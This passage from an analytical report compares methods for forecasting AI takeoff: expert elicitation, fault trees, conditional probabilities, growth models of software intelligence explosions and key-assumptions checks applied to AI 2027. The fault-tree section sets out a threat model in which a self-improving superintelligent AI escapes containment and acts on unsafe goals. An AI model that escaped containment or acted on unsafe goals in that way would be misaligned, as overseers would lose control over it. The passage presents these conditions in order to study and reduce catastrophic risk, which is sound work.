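MTAIR's researchers planned to ask experts for probabilities and have the software calculate the chance of each outcome. In 2021 this was still mostly a plan. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* reports that the team had tested its questioning methods only on its own members. The 2022 summary describes a first implementation that can incorporate probability estimates, but this doesn't show that experts had supplied any, and the project seems to have remained mostly a map of the arguments.

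*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 master's thesis on having language models draw such diagrams, describes MTAIR more generously, listing structured expert interviews and sensitivity analysis among its steps. The project's own account of its interviewing is more reliable.

One reason for the delay is that experts often meant different things by the same words. Asking when high-level AI will arrive is useless if half the experts reject the concept. The team therefore began by asking people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. *Why They Disagree* (2025) supports clarifying terms first. It separates disagreements about forecasts, which new evidence can reduce, from disagreements about definitions, which require translating between people's terms. The MTAIR team was unsure that numbers would ever be worth the effort and thought the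 conceptual map might prove more valuable.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also describes the limits of its takeoff diagram. The diagram had no settled way to count breakthroughs. For each type of high-level AI, it used one fixed likelihood that slightly less computing power would mean much less ability, although that question needed much more detail. It left out intelligence explosions that need hardware and software to improve together, and did little to represent regulation and slow politics.

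The diagram also puts intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on a single scale. The researchers imagine a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%, exactly as the trend predicted. If the better model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, it may be able to run a company. Its economic value would then jump enormously while its test score stayed on trend, but the diagram has only one box for both measures.

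The map's most important gap is the third condition for a software explosion, which it includes with almost no detail. The researchers called this condition a significant point of disagreement that needed more detail in a future version. They identified the crux correctly, since much of the dispute between explosion and slow build five years later is about this condition.

### Fault trees of superintelligence

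*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a smaller diagram, a fault tree, using a method from nuclear safety. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a damaged reactor core, and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. These are joined by AND gates, which require every condition below them to hold, and OR gates, which require only one.

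Their unwanted event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI that arose through self-improvement. It can occur only if six conditions all hold: a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, somebody builds an AI able to start one, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

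The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought many of them too uncertain to estimate without far more research. It is still useful for finding places to intervene, since blocking any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe. It is less useful for analyzing takeoff. A single box covers whether self-improvement can lead to superintelligence at all, so Chalmers's argument and nearly all of Thorstad's objections would have to fit inside it. The speed of takeoff matters only through its effect on the other boxes.

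*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the same model to compare the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on three points of disagreement: whether humans can evaluate an AI's values, whether humans can give it desirable values, and whether it might develop desirable values by itself. The paper found that such disagreements between experts can have a large effect on the estimated risk.

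The reason is that an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events. In an illustration that does not use their figures, one expert gives each of three independent failures a 70% chance and another gives each 30%. The chance that all three occur is then 34% for the first expert and under 3% for the second. Their estimates differ by a factor of just over two for each failure and nearly thirteen for all three together. A tree can therefore show two experts that their large disagreement consists of several moderate ones, which they may find easier to discuss.

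That assumes they accept the same tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about such methods, notes that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the parameters. Engineers who analyse a reactor, by contrast, have its blueprints to show them the structure.

### Probabilities passing through a diagram

The 34% in the last example is correct only if the three failures are independent. The conditions for takeoff probably aren't independent, and MTAIR's three conditions for a software explosion show how much that matters. The numbers in this table are the author's illustration. They assume that high-level AI has arrived, that the three conditions share one cause, and that this cause has a 50% chance of being present. The cause is that AI research is like mathematics in that researchers can make most of their progress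 by thinking.

| Condition | If AI research is like mathematics | If it is not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements do not get much harder | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| No ceiling barely above human level | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Progress depends mainly on intelligence | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **All three** | **58%** | **3%** | **30%** |

Within each of the first two columns, the conditions are independent, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities. This gives about 58% for the first column (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8) and about 3% for the second (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2). The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is their average, 30%. An analyst who ignored the common cause would multiply the figures in the overall column, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, and get 20%, which is a third too low even though each of those figures is correct.

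Multiplying the probabilities step by step also works, provided each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The first condition has a 50% chance. If it holds, AI research is probably like mathematics, so the chance of the second rises from 80% to 86%. If both hold, the chance of the third rises from 50% to 70%. The product, 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.70, is again 30%.

The error grows when evidence arrives. Suppose researchers establish that improvements are not getting much harder. In the linked version, this also makes the other conditions more likely, so the probability of an explosion rises to 60%, compared with only 40% in the version that treats the conditions as independent.

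The error may have less effect further down the diagram. Suppose the chance that advanced AI will be distributed among many projects is 40% with an explosion and 80% without one. The correct 30% for an explosion then gives a 68% chance of distribution, and the mistaken 20% gives 72%. Someone who cares only about how concentrated AI will be could almost ignore the mistake.

OR gates produce the opposite error. If the software path to an explosion has a 30% chance, the hardware path has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 44%. If the same facts about AI research favour both paths, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure is lower. The estimate from a diagram with both kinds of gate can therefore be too high or too low, and the analyst cannot tell which without checking how the events depend on each other.

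### Too many steps, or too good a story?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave him an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an outcome look very unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. He argued that people do this because they forget that a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

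Critics have made the same charge against the best-known calculation of this type about AI. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), which gives about 5%. Carlsmith made each step conditional on the earlier ones, which avoids the error of treating them as independent. This does not remove the reluctance to assign probabilities near 100%, and within a year he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Explicit steps do at least let readers check the arithmetic. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives a different set of six figures for the same argument and reports a product of 5%, but its figures multiply to 6.4%.

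The opposite mistake is to accept a conclusion because each step towards it sounds plausible. A reader who is 90% sure of each of Chalmers's three premises, given the ones before, should be 73% sure of the conclusion. After ten such steps, the figure is 35%. Extra detail can even make a story seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break gave it more than three times the probability that others gave to a break for any reason, even though a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

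Both mistakes occur in the takeoff dispute, and each side tends to notice the other's. A sceptic can list chips, data, experiments, funding and regulation as obstacles, give AI a 60% chance of getting past each, and conclude that it has an 8% chance of getting past all five. An enthusiast can tell a month-by-month story in which every event follows naturally from the last. The sceptic's conclusion depends on whether the obstacles are independent, and the enthusiast's depends on whether the story could go differently at each point and still end in a fast takeoff, because neither the number of steps nor the smoothness of the story is evidence about AI.

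It is also unclear whether experts do better with several narrow questions or one broad one. A critic of one detailed AI risk model suggested asking cybersecurity experts directly about the final outcome. Krys, who replied for the model's builders, said that in their experience detailed questions produced better answers, but that combining those answers reliably into a final figure was a separate problem. A takeoff forecaster can make the estimate both ways and compare the results. If the steps multiply to 10% and the direct answer is 40%, either the diagram is missing a link or a route, or the direct answer rests on a persuasive story.

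Sometimes analysts don't know how the conditions are linked. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that risk analysts can handle uncertainty without asking experts for a probability. A range is a simple alternative to a single figure. If an analyst knows only that the three conditions for a software explosion have overall chances of 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from zero to 50%. That range includes both the 20% calculated by treating the conditions as independent and the 30% calculated by treating them as linked. Only a claim about how the conditions are connected can narrow it.

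## What do mathematical models of takeoff settle, and what do they leave to judgement?

A growth model is a claim, written as equations, about how the conditions for takeoff depend on each other. One person can say that AI will speed up research and another that good ideas are getting harder to find, and both can be right. To put both effects in an equation, they have to give each one a number, so they end up disagreeing about which effect is larger.

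Yudkowsky posed roughly this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked what return a mind gets when it invests its thinking in improving itself. He drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and expected the return to be high. Ten years later, Tom Davidson presented an early detailed model in a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

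Davidson defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that crossing this gap would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If human investment alone raised effective compute, at about threefold a year, this would take eight years. In the full simulation, AI also speeds up work on software and chips and adds to economic growth, and the median time was about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. These estimates stop at roughly human-level AI, where the present dispute over takeoff begins. Davidson guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, but did not focus on that stage.

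### How many doublings does a doubling of effort buy?

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the moment when AI can do all AI research, and holds computing power fixed. In its simplest example, one AI researcher produces one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

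Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

The parameter r, the returns to software research, expresses this in general terms. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when the AI workforce can do twice as much research, whether the same chips run twice as many copies or each copy is more capable. One doubling of software then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the workforce has meanwhile doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before:

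- at r = 0.7, 1.35 times as long, so progress slows
- at r = 1, exactly as long, so growth is steadily exponential
- at r = 3, 0.63 times as long, so progress accelerates.

If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Infinitely many doublings would take 81 days in total, though physical limits would stop the process before then. With r at 0.7 there is no explosion, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this may be close to the current yearly pace of frontier AI progress, including hardware gains.

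Researchers can estimate r before takeoff, while people still do most of the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software efficiency has grown 2.51-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories 2.36-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. Other data give other answers:

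| Data behind the estimate of r | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields of AI and computing | none | 1–4 |

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho produced the chess figure, the only central value below 1, in 2024. A year later, Ho and Whitfill published the estimate for language models and the unadjusted one for computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The last row is from Eth and Davidson, who relied most on language models. The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months. The price of running such models had halved every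 3.6 months, but that fall partly reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so they chose six months, roughly midway between the two.

The adjusted figure of 1.2 involves a great deal of judgement. It comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start from 1.4, the number of times training efficiency in computer vision doubled for each doubling of researchers. They multiply this by 2, because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, and by 1.45 for gains from fine-tuning and similar work after training, which gives about 4. They then lower it to 3, because computing power for experiments will have stopped growing, and to 1.7, because researchers will have no new scale of hardware to exploit. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen over the next few years.

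The factor of 2 is a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If every other step stays the same, using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0 and using 2.5 gives 1.5. The choice of this one factor can therefore decide whether the model predicts that progress accelerates.

### From r to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden go on to simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Three uncertain quantities do most of the work:

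- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

A fourth, less important parameter measures how much speed a company gains from having more researchers work in parallel. The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution, and the other parameters have log-uniform ones, which make every doubling within the range equally likely. A speed-up of 2 to 4 times, for example, is as probable as one of 16 to 32. In each run, r declines steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow.

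In 57% of the runs, at least three years of overall AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. For four-month periods, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60% and 20% and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers." They do trust the rough conclusion that progress could easily be more than three times faster over a year and might be more than ten times faster, but won't be thirty times faster without a major paradigm change.

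The feedback loop adds nothing on balance to the 57%, because the runs in which it speeds progress up roughly cancel those in which progress slows down. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and holds computing power constant, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the loop had no effect and software progress stayed at its new speed, the chance of meeting that requirement would be 60%, given the assumed range for the initial speed-up.

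Software would have to improve 18 times as fast to make three years of progress in four months. The chance of that is 21% at a constant speed and 41% with the loop, so arguments about r matter much more for this shorter period. A sceptic who wants to dispute the 57% should instead question the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden estimated from surveys, thought experiments and a simple economic formula.

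Their roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first, also follows directly from an assumption. A log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has 58% of its probability above 1. With a range from 0.3 to 2.7, which is equally wide on a log scale, the figure would have been 45%.

### When does growth accelerate?

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds the feedback loop around research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. In the model's three stages, AI first takes over all coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The group focuses on taste because extra coding ability helps less and less once a project has more programmers than it can supply with computing power for experiments.

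The condition for acceleration takes four steps to derive. Let S be the efficiency of software, and leave out constant factors.

1. Software grows at the rate S^(1−β) × research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
2. Computing power is fixed and AI already does all the coding, so research effort rises only with taste. Suppose it rises as S^m, which means that each doubling of software brings m doublings of taste.
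3. Software then grows at the rate S^(1−β+m). Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(m−β).
4. Each doubling of S multiplies that growth rate by 2^(m−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long.

Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if m is smaller. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity.

If m − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the first takes three months, software would become infinitely good in just under two years, so the formula must stop applying at some point before then. If m − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last and there is no such date. Whether the formula produces an explosion therefore depends on a modest change in a parameter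 that nobody can measure well.

The difference matters less over the first few years. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. If the first takes three months, all ten take about 17 months when m − β is 0.2 and five years when it is −0.2. With values of only 0.02 and −0.02, they take 28 and 32 months. Only the first of these is technically an explosion, but a government would hardly notice the difference before software reached its limits and the formula stopped applying. Debates about whether the condition holds tend to obscure how similar the two cases would look.

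With Lifland's parameter settings, 38% of simulations meet the condition. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly, and the median run takes five years to get there from fully automated coding. The weakest input is probably m. The modellers assume that a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and that AI continues along the same scale as it improves. If so, an AI three times as far above the median as the best humans would be about 50 times as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments. The support for the scale within the human range includes a survey of 12 people, but surveys can't test whether it holds beyond that range.

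In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to a workforce that grows in proportion to software quality. They replace m with λ, which measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time, so r equals λ ÷ β. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. In their central calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. Continuing the calculation gives infinite progress after 19 months, but Chan and colleagues say that the equations break down in that limit and may not hold at very large amounts of research labour.

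Chan and colleagues' example also shows that r alone does not determine how fast takeoff would be. Their r is about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Without limits, the endless series of doublings would last about four times as long as the first. The medians in Forethought's simulation correspond to exponents of 0.30 and 0.25, which give an r of 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. Without limits, that series would last 29 times as long as its first doubling. When effort and software have both grown at steady rates, historical data can determine the ratio of the two exponents but not their difference. So an estimate of r can suggest that progress will accelerate without showing whether the acceleration would take months or decades.

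### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software explosion its supply by definition stays fixed while AI labour multiplies. The standard economic formula for combining two inputs gives research effort as

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The equal weights are an illustration. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, and more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research however much labour there is. The table shows how many times research effort increases if labour grows and computing power does not.

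| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 4 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the same ceiling of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. Forethought's simulation uses ρ = 0, so it has no such ceiling.

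The first row shows why the recent measurements at Anthropic do not settle the matter. Cotra estimated that effective research labour there had increased about tenfold. At that level, the three columns differ by less than the uncertainty in anyone's measurements, although they imply very different futures. The last row could distinguish an explosion from a slow build, but nobody can observe it yet.

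Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software explosion would probably not last beyond one tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect several. Epoch AI, in a passage that Forethought quotes, says the outcome depends crucially on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and that there is "no good estimate of this key parameter".

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), made a first attempt to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They looked at how AI companies' use of the two varied with their relative prices. If the inputs are easy to substitute, companies should shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. In their baseline model the inputs were strong substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for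 frontier experiments needing more computing power as frontier models grow, the inputs were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so extra labour alone would achieve almost nothing. The same data supported opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues point out that this does not help if useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Better software also reduces the compute needed to train a given model, so companies train larger models and need larger experiments.

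Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and AI might get better at this or move to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Davidson and Houlden add that growth in computing power has not let companies run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, since those models have grown too. If progress has been fast anyway, experiments at that scale may not be the bottleneck. This is some evidence, but companies have also run many more smaller experiments over the same period.

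Training time could also slow the loop. Frontier runs can last three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the third doubling already takes only about two and a half months. More efficient training can shorten the runs, and companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either would help.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments to replace this kind of inference from old data. A company could randomly give some research teams more people and others more computing power, and see which teams progress faster, but that would be expensive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the existing estimates inconclusive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in such a trial. Asking research managers how much more they would achieve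 with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be even cheaper.

### One kind of progress or two?

If software quality is a single number, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

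Tadepalli therefore models two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

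No one has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. That is a strong assumption, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how easy their results are to check.

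On these figures the return for capability is 3.45 and the return for efficiency is 1.07, and each has to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and that the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The more useful finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and that knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

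Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current feedback loop in AI research sustains itself. In this loop, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

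Cunningham and colleagues put the effect of research effort on algorithms at about 1, and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. To cross the threshold, the effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and say it has been rising. That gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs, far closer to the threshold than in Naam's calculation.

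Their result is fragile. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, about as fast as research effort grows, but one of the published estimates they cite is tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the effect of effort on algorithms from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell which correction is larger because they don't know how the companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

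### Limits and missing data

How much software can improve before reaching its limits is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research will need about 10^28 calculations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. That suggests room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. After that, they expect another 10^4-fold to 10^10-fold improvement from better data, better learning algorithms and closer coordination than human brains can manage.

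Davidson and Houlden got the second range by guessing several separate factors, multiplying them, and lowering the top end because it seemed too high and they might have counted some gains twice. The result is far beyond any efficiency gain on record. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no example much larger than that. They describe this part of the model as a massive remaining uncertainty.

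Progress could also stall well before any general limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the training process but not others. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. As the improved parts need fewer resources, the unimproved parts account for most of the resources used, and overall progress slows again.

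The historical record is also weak because software and computing power have grown together for more than a decade, so some apparent software progress may depend on larger computers. The transformer architecture, for example, brings large gains at high levels of computing power but relatively small ones at low levels. Chan and colleagues expect this dependence to make estimates of r too high for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which biases them downward. The measure of effort is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, and the result changes with where one draws the field's boundary.

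### What an equation adds, and where the guesses go

A competing-hypotheses matrix could include a row for the claim that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, and most analysts would probably rate it as evidence for fade. An argument map would attach the claim as an objection to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Neither could show how much harder ideas must get before progress slows. In Eth and Davidson's example, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before. Below that rate, progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's objection that ideas are scarce then becomes a disagreement about how fast the required effort grows, and his figures on drugs and computer chips are relevant only if AI research resembles those fields.

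Models can also show which measurements are worth making. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty, even though most public argument about AI progress is about time horizons. A matrix can identify rows that separate the hypotheses, but it cannot show that one uncertain number matters more than all the others combined.

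The models still depend on guesses. Some are in the form of the equations, as when Forethought sets ρ to 0 and so rules out a ceiling from computing power. Others are in the parameter ranges. The chance of acceleration is about 60% in Forethought's model, 38% with Lifland's settings and 49% in Tadepalli's. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence of agreement, because they are probabilities of different things. Any model whose ranges extend well to both sides of the threshold will also give a figure near one half, which mostly reflects how unsure the modeller is.

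The models are also not independent of each other. Nearly all of them use the same equation from the economics of innovation, so if it fails at very high rates of growth, most of these forecasts fail too. Many of the models' estimates come from Epoch AI's data. Davidson is an author of the 2023 report, both Forethought models and Chan and colleagues' paper, and commented on Tadepalli's.

Modellers also adjust the results afterwards. Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo called the model the best existing one of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on when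 advanced AI will arrive. Readers can see the 17-point adjustment, but the 43% also rests partly on guesses, since the AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data.

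## Can a key-assumptions check find what a takeoff forecast depends on?

A growth model can also depend on things that the modeller never thought to write down. Analysts use a key-assumptions check to bring such premises into the open. The *Tradecraft Primer* describes four steps:

1. Write the judgement down where everyone can see it.
2. List the premises that must be true for it to hold, including any that nobody has stated.
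3. Ask of each premise why people believe it, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the judgement cannot do without, and note what information would show that each has failed.

Heuer and Pherson's handbook adds a step in which analysts sort premises as solid, correct with some qualifications, or unsupported. The unsupported premises are the judgement's key uncertainties.

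The primer applies the key-assumptions check to the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002, when people assumed that a lone gunman was driving a white van. The attackers were two men in a blue car. Asking how anyone knew about the van might have made the searchers look harder at other cars, though it would not have found the two men.

A key-assumptions check takes no position on whether the forecast is right, whereas a devil's advocate builds the strongest case against a conclusion, without necessarily believing it. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. For takeoff, the prompt might be "It is January 2029 and people still do most AI research. What happened?"

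### What the evidence supports

The main argument for the key-assumptions check is that it sounds sensible. No published experiment seems to have tested it by itself. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review for RAND by Artner, Girven and Bruce, comes closest. They read 63 intelligence papers and found signs of structured techniques in 18. One CIA paper was built around an assumptions check. Its analysts took four premises behind a widely shared judgement, weighed the evidence for each, and asked whether any had once been true but no longer was. The reviewers thought this helped the analysts consider several plausible outcomes. They also found a memo from another office that rested on a crucial and debatable assumption, and thought a check would have improved it.

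Across the sample, papers that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the rest mostly assumed that current trends would continue. But these are the opinions of reviewers who could see which papers used a technique and who did not score accuracy. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already had several possible outcomes. In interviews, many analysts complained that the techniques took too long.

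Researchers have tested devil's advocacy much more, and the results seem to conflict. Coulthart's evaluation favoured it, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it did not make people really re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their preferred hypothesis. The results differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. An appointed critic seems to be better than none, but less useful than someone who really disagrees. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with a single expert recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, real dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than devil's advocates did.

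The evidence on premortems is thinner. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people think of more reasons for an outcome when told that it has definitely happened. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. In a 2010 experiment with 178 people, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a longer list of reasons may not include better ones. Imagining the future in detail can also make predictions less accurate, as developing scenarios did in two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Artner and colleagues mention.

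### Eight premises behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good subject for a check because it was published with the research behind its scenario. Even writing down the judgement to be checked is harder than it looks. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to make the timelines and other main points the most likely ones, but knowingly filled in details that were individually unlikely, so a check should cover only the main points. In the scenario, a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

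The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for this to happen, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. Many readers had taken it as their median, the date by which they thought this more likely than not. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though the median is much later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

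The forecast uses METR's time horizon, here measured at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The simpler of its two timelines models extends the trend in time horizons to a level that the forecasters think would be enough for a superhuman coder. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* then estimates how long each later step would take, and states that this requires intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

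The classifications in the next table are the author's. Most of the effects come from comparisons that the forecasters published later.

| Premise | Support in April 2025 | Sign that it is failing | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks in METR's tests are like long tasks in real research | Qualified: a steady trend, but on test tasks | AI does long test tasks but only short jobs inside companies | Later, possibly by years |
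| Each doubling of the time horizon is faster than the last | Unsupported: mostly conceptual arguments | Doubling times stop shrinking | 20 months later |
| Some known time horizon is enough for a superhuman coder | Unsupported: guesses from six weeks to ten years | AI passes the mark and companies still need programmers | From a few months to over two years |
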